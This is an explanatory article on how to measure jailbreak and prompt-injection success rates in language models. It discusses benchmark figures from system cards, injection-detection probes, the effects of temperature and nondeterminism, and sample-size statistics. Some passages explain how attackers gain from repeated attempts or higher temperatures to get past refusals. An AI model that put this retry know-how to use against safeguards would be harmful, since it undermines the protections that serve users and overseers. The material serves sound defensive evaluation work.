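Even two figures for the same model and the same number of attempts may not be comparable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported Gray Swan's attack success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The later card for Opus 4.6 gives the rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts as 16.5%. By then Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped including attacks that came from the user instead of from outside material. Comparing the old 63% for Opus 4.5 with the new 14.8% for Opus 4.6 would suggest a large improvement, but the card describes the two models as comparable on this test.

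Claude models eventually did so well on that benchmark that it no longer separated one release from the next. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced it with a harder set of indirect prompt injections and reported attack success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% after one attempt to 2.0% after 15, and the rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% to 20.0%. Contest participants wrote these attacks too, for new tasks that build on an earlier Gray Swan competition. CAISI helped analyse that earlier competition, in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models.

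Anthropic points out that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. This compares a one-query rate with an any-of-15 rate, but the mismatch doesn't weaken the result for Opus 5, because more attempts can only raise an any-of-$k$ rate. The jailbreak comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 also mixed one reply with 392, but there the extra attempts favored the new method. Some doubt remains about the Opus 5 comparison because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards that the Claude models lacked in this test.

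By September 2026 the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37, where a scenario is one task with one harmful goal for the attacker. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists attack success rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was now 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July, but the September test used a larger set of attacks and some requests went to an older model. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is therefore comparable to Opus 5's September rate, not its July rate. That 1.0% is an average over very different settings. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases and in none of the cases that involved other tools.

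VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found attack success rates for multiple attempts only in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google's nor Meta's documents showed how success rose with repeated attempts. A single score might be the success rate for one query or for the best of many tries, so buyers have to find out which it is before comparing models.

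### Share of attempts and share of scenarios

Anthropic's recent cards also give two rates for some tests: the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once. The first corresponds to a one-query rate and the second to an any-of-$k$ rate, except that the attacker may change the text between attempts. In the July coding tests, for example, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended reasoning. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios.

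If those successes had been equally likely in every scenario, as in system B, the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios. The attacker broke only 13, which suggests that the weaknesses clustered in certain tasks. A developer would need both percentages to see this clustering, and could then look for a common cause in those tasks.

The two rates can also lead to opposite judgements of the same safeguard. In the September card, Anthropic tested probes that inspect the material an agent reads and flag anything that resembles a hidden instruction. The tests used the same 40 coding scenarios and two automated attackers, one of which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning:

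| Attacker | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken without probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The probes reduced successful attempts by 85% against the earlier attacker and 80% against the stronger one. They protected 16 scenarios against the earlier attacker but none against the stronger one. The probes would make an agent much safer against a single injection from the stronger attacker, but an attacker with 200 tries at a scenario would still get through.

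When the per-attempt success rate $p$ is much smaller than $1/k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is close to $kp$, so halving $p$ roughly halves it. While $p$ stays well above $1/k$, success within $k$ attempts is nearly certain, and even a large cut in $p$ makes little difference. For all 200 independent attempts on a scenario to fail more often than not, each attempt would have to succeed less than about 0.35% of the time. With the probes in place, the stronger attacker's average per-attempt success rate was still about 50 times higher than that.

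Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and could try each one 200 times. If an attacker can make only one or two attempts before someone notices, the drop from 90.93% to 18.21% is the more useful measure of how well the probes work.

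## Setting temperature and top-p and checking what else varies

A success rate applies only to the settings used to measure it, so a tester has to choose them first. The tester should start with the deployed settings. If a company runs its support chatbot at a temperature of 0.7, an attack that works at 0.7 matters even if it fails at zero, because customers only use the model at 0.7. Testers often choose zero because they expect it to remove the randomness, but testing at zero can hide an unstable adversarial example. For example, the success probability of the forbidden request retold as a story fell from 0.30 to 0.00 when the tester lowered the temperature.

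A visitor to a chatbot cannot change its temperature, but a developer who pays for API access sometimes can, and anyone who downloads an open model always can. When attackers can choose the settings, the tester needs results at several of them.

Temperature and top-p interact, so it is best to change one at a time. In the invented example with three possible first tokens, with top-p at 1, which removes no tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance that the reply opens with an answer from 9.0% to 1.6%. With top-p at 0.95, the same change reduces it from 9.0% to zero. With top-p at 0.85, the chance is zero at both temperatures, and a tester would conclude that temperature has no effect. A tester who changed both settings together could not tell which had mattered. Changing them separately can miss combinations that matter, so a few are worth testing at the end.

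The clean input also needs testing at every setting, because its failure rate changes with temperature. An altered input that has a higher failure rate than the clean one at temperature 0.3 may not have a higher rate at 1.0.

### Which settings a tester can still control

Some commercial models no longer offer these controls. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic told developers to set temperature or top-p but not both. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic now tells them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a setting that keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens), and the API returns an error for some values. Testers cannot compare temperatures of 0 and 1 on these models, and any $p$ they measure applies to the sampling Anthropic has chosen.

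An error message at least alerts the tester, but some services ignore settings without returning one. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that it will ignore all three settings for Claude Opus 4.7. A script that requests a temperature of 0 will still run without an error, and its author may publish the results as "temperature 0". TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide for software developers, also notes that some reasoning models ignore temperature. A simple check is to send a harmless open-ended prompt, such as a request for a short poem, 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the highest. If the two sets of poems are equally varied, the setting probably does nothing.

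Newer settings can matter as much as the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much it reasons. Developers cannot switch reasoning off, but they can control its depth by choosing one of five effort levels. The default is "high" for Fable 5.2 and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5, so a script that leaves the level unset will test the two models under different conditions. Reasoning also counts towards the output length limit. If the limit is low, the model can reach it before writing any visible text, and a grader may then record a failed attack. Developers can also have the API resend refused requests to an older Claude model. A tester who leaves that option on will attribute some of the older model's replies to the newer one.

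Testers who run open models on their own computers control every setting, including the random seed, so the best measurements of temperature's effects come from these models. Most of them are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

### How temperature changes the spread of success probabilities

Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect in the same experiment that cast doubt on the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31. They used 100 harmful requests and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). For each request, they drew 49 replies under each of 49 settings of temperature, top-p and top-k, for a total of 240,100 replies per model. They also tried temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, above the original study's maximum of 1.0.

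The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-p and top-k, while the one-query rate reported earlier stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. Most settings therefore made little difference to someone who sends each request once, which partly contradicts the original study's conclusion that some settings make a model more vulnerable.

This happened because, as the temperature rose, many requests succeeded less often, while others went from practically never succeeding to succeeding occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate, but not in the chance of succeeding at least once in 49 queries. A request whose success probability $p$ falls from 1.0 to 0.8 is still almost certain to succeed at least once, but a request whose $p$ rises from 0 to 0.05 goes from no chance to a 92% chance.

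A simplified model shows why temperature pushes probabilities in both directions. Suppose that a reply can open only with a refusal or an answer, and that the opening settles the verdict. If an input's success probability is $p_1$ at a temperature of 1 and $p_T$ at a temperature of $T$, then

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{1/T}$$

The fraction on each side is the odds of success. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, and raising it to 2 takes their square root. An input that succeeds 10% of the time at a temperature of 1 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 81 at 0.5 and 1 to 3 at 2. An input that succeeds 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1 at 0.5 and 3 to 1 at 2. The table gives the results for a set of only these two inputs.

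| Temperature | First input | Second input | One-query rate | Any-of-10 rate | All-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 50% | 97% | 3% |

With a cut-off of 0.95, the second input is a stable adversarial example at temperature 0.5 and an unstable one at the other two temperatures. A tester who reported only the one-query rate would see no effect of temperature. An attacker who can retry until one attempt succeeds would prefer the highest temperature, while one who needs ten successes in a row would prefer the lowest.

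The symmetry in the table is a simplification. Real replies involve thousands of possible tokens at every step. A high temperature also lets in tokens that make no sense, and a garbled reply rarely counts as a success.

### Mixed verdicts at four temperatures

Larsen found a similar pattern with the 876 plain harmful requests described earlier. The four models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and each request drew five replies at each temperature (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), with top-p fixed at 1.0. A grader sorted every reply into one of three categories: refusal, partial answer or full compliance. The Safety Stability Index of a request is the share of its replies that fall into the most common category:

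$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\ n_{\text{partial}},\ n_{\text{comply}})}{N}$$

Each $n$ is the number of replies in that category, and $N$ is the total. The earlier request for a copyrighted passage, which one model refused in 10 of 20 replies, has an index of 0.50.

To isolate the effect of temperature, Larsen also calculated the index from the five replies at each temperature. Averaged over the four models, the index fell from 0.977 at a temperature of 0 to 0.942 at 1.0. The flip rate, the share of requests whose five replies did not all fall into the same category, rose from 7.8% to 19.4%.

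| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% |

For Qwen 3 and Gemma, most of the rise in flip rate came between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, so a "low" temperature is a poor substitute for zero. Llama's flip rate kept climbing above 0.3, so one model's curve is of little use for predicting another's.

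Replies were not more dangerous on average when flips were more frequent. Full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suspects that replies at that temperature were less coherent and engaged less with the request. Many flips were also mild, between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of requests with mixed verdicts over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

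The flip rate also depends on the number of replies. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and refuses otherwise, 23% of five-reply tests and 64% of 20-reply tests will show a flip. The percentages in the table can therefore be compared with one another, but not with flip rates from studies that used more seeds.

Larsen warns that an attacker could exploit the variation by repeating a request, and reports a median of two queries before the first full answer. That median covers only the 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model that produced full compliance at least once in 20 queries. The other 87% never did, though some may still have a small nonzero $p$, because an input that succeeds 2% of the time has a 67% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

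The stability of responses differed by type of harmful request. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% had an index below 0.8, whereas none of the 15 about self-harm did. Training may reflect the fact that developers disagree less about self-harm than about whether a model may reproduce song lyrics.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

A temperature of 0 removes the random draw, so any variation has to come from the scores. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the stored sum has too few digits to keep the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding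 0.1 gives 0.1. A model adds up thousands of products to compute each score, but the differences are usually tiny and change the reply only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score.

The same request can get different replies because a server handles requests from different users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same replies, but no user controls what the others send. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch size as the largest source of variation. Engineers often blamed graphics processors instead, because they run many calculations in parallel and might finish them in a different order each time. But Thinking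 Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The lab then switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines and 26 without them, so a commercial provider has a reason to leave the variation in. Testers who run open models can use the deterministic mode that LMSYS built into SGLang, a widely used program for serving them.

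Small rounding differences can also grow in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which may change the output by far more than the original rounding error. In some designs each expert also accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, so another user's text can displace a token from its expert. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture of experts, and fixing the order of the additions was enough to make its replies identical. The router may therefore have magnified the variation in that experiment, but it was not an independent source of it.

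*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* shows that the answer itself can change between runs, not just wording that wouldn't affect a grader's verdict, such as the phrase for Feynman's birthplace. It tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at 0, top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15% between runs. The table gives four of the results from tests in which the prompt included a few solved examples.

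| Model and task | Same text in all 10 runs | Same answer in all 10 | Correct in all 10 | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 46% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50% | 44% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76% | 89% | 34% | 39% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7% | 3% | 75% |

These were ordinary, unaltered questions. On college mathematics, GPT-4o got 44% of the questions right every time, 12% wrong every time and the remaining 44% right only sometimes. Keeping only the questions it had answered correctly once would therefore still leave many chance failures in the results, even at temperature 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more consistent on the same questions but much less accurate.

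Longer replies tended to be less consistent, which fits the near-tie explanation, since every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had the lowest agreement between answers on seven of the eight tasks. Expert routing may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole cause, because the hosted Llama 3 70B, which has no experts, also did not give the same full text ten times for any college mathematics question.

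The hosted version of Llama 3 8B failed in the same way on those questions. But when the researchers ran the model on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. They can only guess at what happens inside the commercial services, but this result suggests that the nondeterminism comes from how providers serve the model rather than from the model itself.

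In Larsen's tests at a temperature of 0, the wording of replies varied much more than the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 17.6%. Their flip rates were 5.1% and 9.2%, and some of those flips came from the grader. A tester who counts different texts will therefore overestimate how often an attack's outcome changes.

The opposite mistake is to treat near-copies as separate attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that 100 draws at temperature 0 with a fixed seed had been practically one attempt repeated. Counting the distinct replies would reveal this problem.

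### When the model itself changes

Batching and sampling make replies vary even when the model stays the same. Providers also replace or adjust models, which can change the probability that an adversarial example succeeds. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes upgrades, which are new versions, from updates, which are smaller changes to a model that keeps its name. It reports that OpenAI emails users about some updates but makes others without notice.

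To look for such changes, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same clean and adversarial classification questions every week from late January 2024, at a temperature of 0. They had prepared the adversarial wording in advance with other models. On February 16, OpenAI pointed the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a newer version. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean questions dropped that week in three of the five tasks and rose in a fourth, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. In the fifth, accuracy hardly changed on clean questions but improved on adversarial ones. GPT-4's results barely changed over the whole period.

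OpenAI's release notes mentioned this switch. A tester who used the general name and missed the notes could still have credited a new defence with the improvement in the fifth task, or blamed it for the losses in the other three. Where a provider offers names for specific dated versions, testers should use them.

An upgrade can also improve results on one kind of attack and worsen them on another. The GPT-3.5 version from November 2023 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it. But without solved examples, it classified only 18.9% of clean film-review sentences correctly, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two. Liu and colleagues found that its replies often didn't follow the required format, so part of the low score reflects a failure to follow instructions rather than poor judgement. A tester who ran only the jailbreak test or only the classification test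 would have misjudged the upgrade.

Small fluctuations continued after the February switch, and Liu and colleagues suspect further unannounced updates. That is possible, but varying batch sizes can also produce small changes at a temperature of 0, although the one-word answers in these tests left less room for such changes than long replies would. To decide, one can compare the changes from week to week with those between repeated runs in the same week. If they are about the same size, there is no need to assume an update.

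### Separating the sources of variation

A tester can separate these causes by adding them one at a time:

1. Write down the full configuration, including the dated model version, the system prompt, the settings left at their defaults, the output limit, the tools, and any gateway between the tester and the provider. Save every reply in full, with the time.
2. Grade some of the saved replies again. If the verdict on an unchanged reply differs, the grader is part of the variation.
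3. If the model is open, run it in a deterministic mode at a temperature of 0 and send the input 100 times. All the replies should be identical. If they are not, something in the configuration is still changing, such as a date in the system prompt or the results of a web search.
4. Send the input another 100 times at a temperature of 0 with ordinary serving software, while the server handles a varying number of other requests. Any new variation comes from batching and rounding.
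5. Raise the temperature and top-p to their deployed values, one after the other, and use a different seed for each query. This adds the variation from sampling.
6. On the live service, send a fixed set of clean and adversarial inputs at different times of day and again every week. Shuffle the order, so that a busy hour or an update affects both kinds of input equally.

Testers who have only API access to a model have to skip the third and fourth steps. If they also cannot set the temperature, they cannot distinguish the effects of sampling from those of rounding, but they can still distinguish both from a change in the model.

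Here are invented results for one jailbreak, after a check has found the grader consistent:

| Run of 100 identical queries | Different texts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Own computer, temperature 0, deterministic mode | 1 | 0 |
| Own computer, temperature 0, ordinary mode | 14 | 3 |
| Own computer, temperature 0.7 | 100 | 22 |
| Provider's API, temperature 0.7, first week | 100 | 24 |
| Provider's API, temperature 0.7, fifth week | 100 | 61 |

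Rounding differences alone make this jailbreak work occasionally, and sampling accounts for most of its other successes on the tester's own computer. Chance typically produces a difference of about six between two such runs, so it can easily explain the gap between 22 and 24, but the jump from 24 to 61 is far too large to be chance. If the plain request still fails as often as it did in the first week, the provider has probably changed something that makes this particular jailbreak work better, and the tester should measure $p$ again before comparing it with any earlier result.

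## Deciding how many times to repeat each query

The right number of repeats depends on the claim the tester wants to make. A hundred queries are enough to detect a jump from 24 successes to 61, but too few to show that an input succeeds less than 1% of the time. Showing that an input can succeed at all takes only one genuine success, so a hundred queries are far more than a tester needs for that.

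The easiest results to interpret are runs in which every query ended the same way. A tester who has seen only failures in $n$ independent queries can ask how large $p$ could be before such a run, which has probability $(1-p)^n$, became implausible. The usual convention sets the limit at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 10 queries this gives 0.26. An input that works 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in one test out of 20, so the tester can claim only that $p$ is below 26%. This figure is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, which means that bounds calculated this way are too low in at most 5% of tests. After 100 failures the bound is 3%. When $n$ is about 30 or more, $3/n$ is a good approximation.

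Solving the same equation for $n$ gives the number of consecutive failures the tester needs. Showing that $p$ is below 1% takes 299 failures.

If all $n$ queries succeed, the tester uses $p^n$ instead of $(1-p)^n$, and the lower bound on $p$ is $0.05^{1/n}$. It takes 29 straight successes to show that $p$ is above 0.90, 59 to show that it is above 0.95, and 299 to show that it is above 0.99. A tester therefore needs at least 59 queries to call an input stable at the 0.95 cut-off.

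Five repeats is a common choice, but it gives a very rough estimate of $p$. Five successes show only that $p$ is above 55%, and five failures only that it is below 45%. An input with a $p$ of 0.8 succeeds all five times in 33% of tests and so looks stable. An input with a $p$ of 0.1 fails all five times in 59% of tests, so the tester misses it. With 30 repeats, these error rates fall to 0.1% and 4%.

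Calling an input unstable also requires repeating the clean input. The forbidden request retold as a story has a $p$ of 0.30, against 0.01 for the plain request, so 25 queries of each would reveal the difference nearly nine times in ten. If the clean input fails 15% of the time and the altered input fails 30% of the time, detecting the difference about as reliably takes about 130 queries of each. If the altered input fails only 25% of the time, it takes about 270 of each.

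### Mixed results and borderline inputs

Most unstable inputs produce a mixture of successes and failures. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, extends the same reasoning to these results. After $x$ successes in $n$ queries, the lower bound $p_L$ is the value of $p$ at which $x$ or more successes would have a probability of 5%, and the upper bound $p_U$ is the value at which $x$ or fewer would:

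$$\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.05 \qquad\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Most statistical software can solve these equations. For a two-sided 95% interval, a tester replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in each equation. The 24 successes in 100 then give an interval from 16% to 34%, and the 61 successes give 51% to 71%.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) applies the same interval to a set of prompts, each sent once. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the interval for the success rate on similar prompts runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Common jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts, and Beyer and colleagues found that papers rarely report this uncertainty.

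The 59-query test has a weakness that its 95% confidence level conceals. It rarely passes an input that falls short of the cut-off, but it also fails many that clear it. An input with a $p$ of 0.99 gets through 59 queries without a failure only 55% of the time. A longer test can allow a few failures and still pass an input at or below 0.95 no more than 5% of the time:

| Failures allowed | Queries needed | Chance that an input with p = 0.99 passes | Chance that an input with p = 0.97 passes |
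|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 17% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 23% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 28% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 32% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 37% |

An input with a $p$ of 0.97 is stable by definition, but it usually fails even the longest of these tests because it is close to the cut-off. "Not shown to be stable" is therefore a more accurate label for a failed test than "unstable". Separating 0.97 from 0.95 takes many hundreds of queries per input, so it is often more sensible to publish the interval instead.

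### More inputs or more repeats

A tester with a fixed budget can spend it on repeats or on new inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for an average score. If a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from a larger population and sends each one $K$ times, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)}$$

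$\operatorname{Var}(p)$ measures how much $p$ varies between inputs, and $\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the average variance due to chance within a single input. Repeats reduce only the second part, whereas new inputs reduce both. In Miller's example, $p$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6.

| Inputs | Repeats of each | Total queries | Standard error for the wider population | Standard error for these inputs only |
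|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

Using 900 extra queries on new inputs reduces the error for the wider population by about twice the factor that using them on repeats does. Even unlimited repeats of the same 100 inputs would leave an error of 2.9 points. The last column applies when the tester cares only about the inputs at hand, such as a fixed collection of known attacks. Differences between inputs then add no uncertainty, and repeats are as useful as new inputs. CAISI calls accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy" and accuracy on the fixed inputs "benchmark accuracy", and a tester should state which one an error bar describes.

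A common mistake is to treat 100 inputs with ten repeats each as 1,000 independent results. Here, that would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the true figure for the wider population. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which drew ten replies per prompt at several temperatures and top-p values, avoided this mistake by combining each prompt's replies before further analysis. Ten rewordings of one question raise a similar problem because they tend to succeed or fail together. On a real reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

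How much repeats help depends on the inputs. In system A from the earlier comparison, where each input either always or never succeeds, repeats add nothing. In system B, where every input succeeds 20% of the time, a repeat is as informative as a new input. A small pilot can show which case is closer. The tester can send each input twice and measure the share of inputs whose two verdicts conflict, which would be 0% in A and about 32% in B. Half of that share estimates $\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]$.

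*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that one response per prompt is the best use of a fixed number of responses when more prompts are available at no extra cost. Adversarial inputs are seldom free. If making one costs as much as $c$ queries, the best number of repeats is about

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]}{\operatorname{Var}(p)}}$$

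With the evenly spread $p$ and inputs that each cost as much as 50 queries, this comes to ten repeats.

A tester can also run out of new inputs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of allocating a budget on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Under the first strategy, which used as many questions as possible once each, error stopped falling when the questions ran out. Another strategy also began by adding questions, which accounted for 80% of the variance, but then varied the wording of the prompt and eventually had half the error of the first. Varying the wording suits a test of general ability, but it cannot measure the $p$ of a particular adversarial example, because a reworded input is a different input.

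Repeats become more valuable when a tester compares two models, or the same model before and after a defence, on the same inputs. Inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between inputs cancels out, and random variation between responses to the same input makes up a larger share of the remaining noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variation for many pairs of models and found that the variation between responses to the same question was typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models' overall scores requires a gap of about 11 points to rule out chance. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeats reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

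Miller warns against lowering the temperature as a way to remove chance with fewer queries. Suppose each answer is a single true-or-false token and $p$ is again spread evenly at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, every $p$ above 0.5 becomes 1 and every $p$ below it becomes 0. The variance between inputs triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error for 100 inputs is 5.0 points however often the tester repeats them. At a temperature of 1, ten repeats would reduce it to 3.2 points.

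These calculations all concern averages. Classifying individual inputs takes repeats, and 59 queries for each of 1,000 inputs would come to 59,000.

### When to stop

When an attack tool stops at its first success, on query $n$, a tester may be tempted to record a success rate of $1/n$, which is too high on average. With a true $p$ of 0.1, one test in ten succeeds on the first query and records 100%, and another 9% succeed on the second and record 50%. Long runs of failures bring the average down, but not far enough:

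$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

This is 0.26 for a $p$ of 0.1. For a $p$ of 0.01 it is 0.047, almost five times the true value.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of queries in advance and send them all. Alternatively, a tester can keep querying until the input reaches a set number of successes, at least two, and then leave the final success out of both the success count and the query count. Estimates made this way average exactly $p$. For example, if the target is five successes and the fifth comes on query 41, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%.

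Extending a test after seeing its results causes a subtler error. Suppose a tester plans 59 queries, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 93 because the earlier table allows one failure there. Each row of that table is valid only if the tester chose it beforehand. With a second chance to pass, an input with a $p$ of 0.95 gets the label "stable" 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that rate.

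A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies it to software agents, where repeats are expensive. A fixed test needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Wald's test compares two values of $p$. To classify an input at the 0.95 cut-off, a tester could compare 0.95 with 0.99. A success is about 1.04 times as likely if $p$ is 0.99 (0.99/0.95), and a failure is five times as likely if $p$ is 0.95 (0.05/0.01). The tester starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 1.04 after each success and divides it by five after each failure, and stops when the ratio favours one value by 19 to 1.

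Because one failure cancels about 39 successes, the tester can keep a running score instead of multiplying. The score starts at 0, rises by 1 for each success and falls by 39 for each failure. At +72 the tester calls the input stable, and at −72 or below the tester stops without calling it stable. An input with a $p$ of 0.95 passes about 5% of the time, and one with a $p$ of 0.99 fails about 3% of the time. The test averages about 110 queries for the input at 0.99 and 80 for the one at 0.95, compared with 181 for a fixed test of similar accuracy. An input that works half the time usually fails the test after about four queries.

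Wald's test saves the most runs on inputs far from the cut-off, which may explain why it cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments, although he cites about 50% as typical. Inputs near the cut-off can need many runs, so the tester should set a maximum number of runs in advance and record "undecided" if the test reaches it. Bhardwaj calls this result "inconclusive". Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, also allows an undecided verdict when testing whether a model's error rate on one question is within a set limit, and notes that questions near the limit need the most samples.

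*CITE* (2026) tests when a model's repeated answers are sufficient to certify a result. Its sequential method had a certification rate up to 8.7 percentage points lower than a method designed for a fixed number of samples. However, the sequential method's guarantee holds no matter when the tester stops, while the fixed method's does not.

Another option is to stop when an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when the 97% interval around a score is narrower than a chosen width. In tests with about 200 items and ten planned repeats of each, it skipped 57% to 97% of the queries, and the average scores moved by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those savings apply to average scores, because ten repeats cannot determine a single input's $p$ to within a few points without strong assumptions.

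Such a tool is less reliable when successes are rare, because a long run of failures makes the estimate look precise. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, Pilditch's tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is. The main experiment did not trigger this safeguard, since its lowest score was about 5%.

### A two-stage plan

When a tester has many inputs to classify, a short screen can save most of the queries. Suppose 10 of 100 inputs have a $p$ of 0.99, 20 have a $p$ of 0.30 and 70 have a $p$ of 0.01. The tester doesn't know this and sends each input five times, keeping those that succeed at least four times. Almost all of the first 10 will pass the screen, along with perhaps one of the 20.

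The tester then sends each remaining input 124 more times and calls it stable if it fails no more than twice. The whole procedure takes about 1,800 queries, compared with 12,400 for sending every input 124 times, and it identifies about 9 of the 10 stable inputs.

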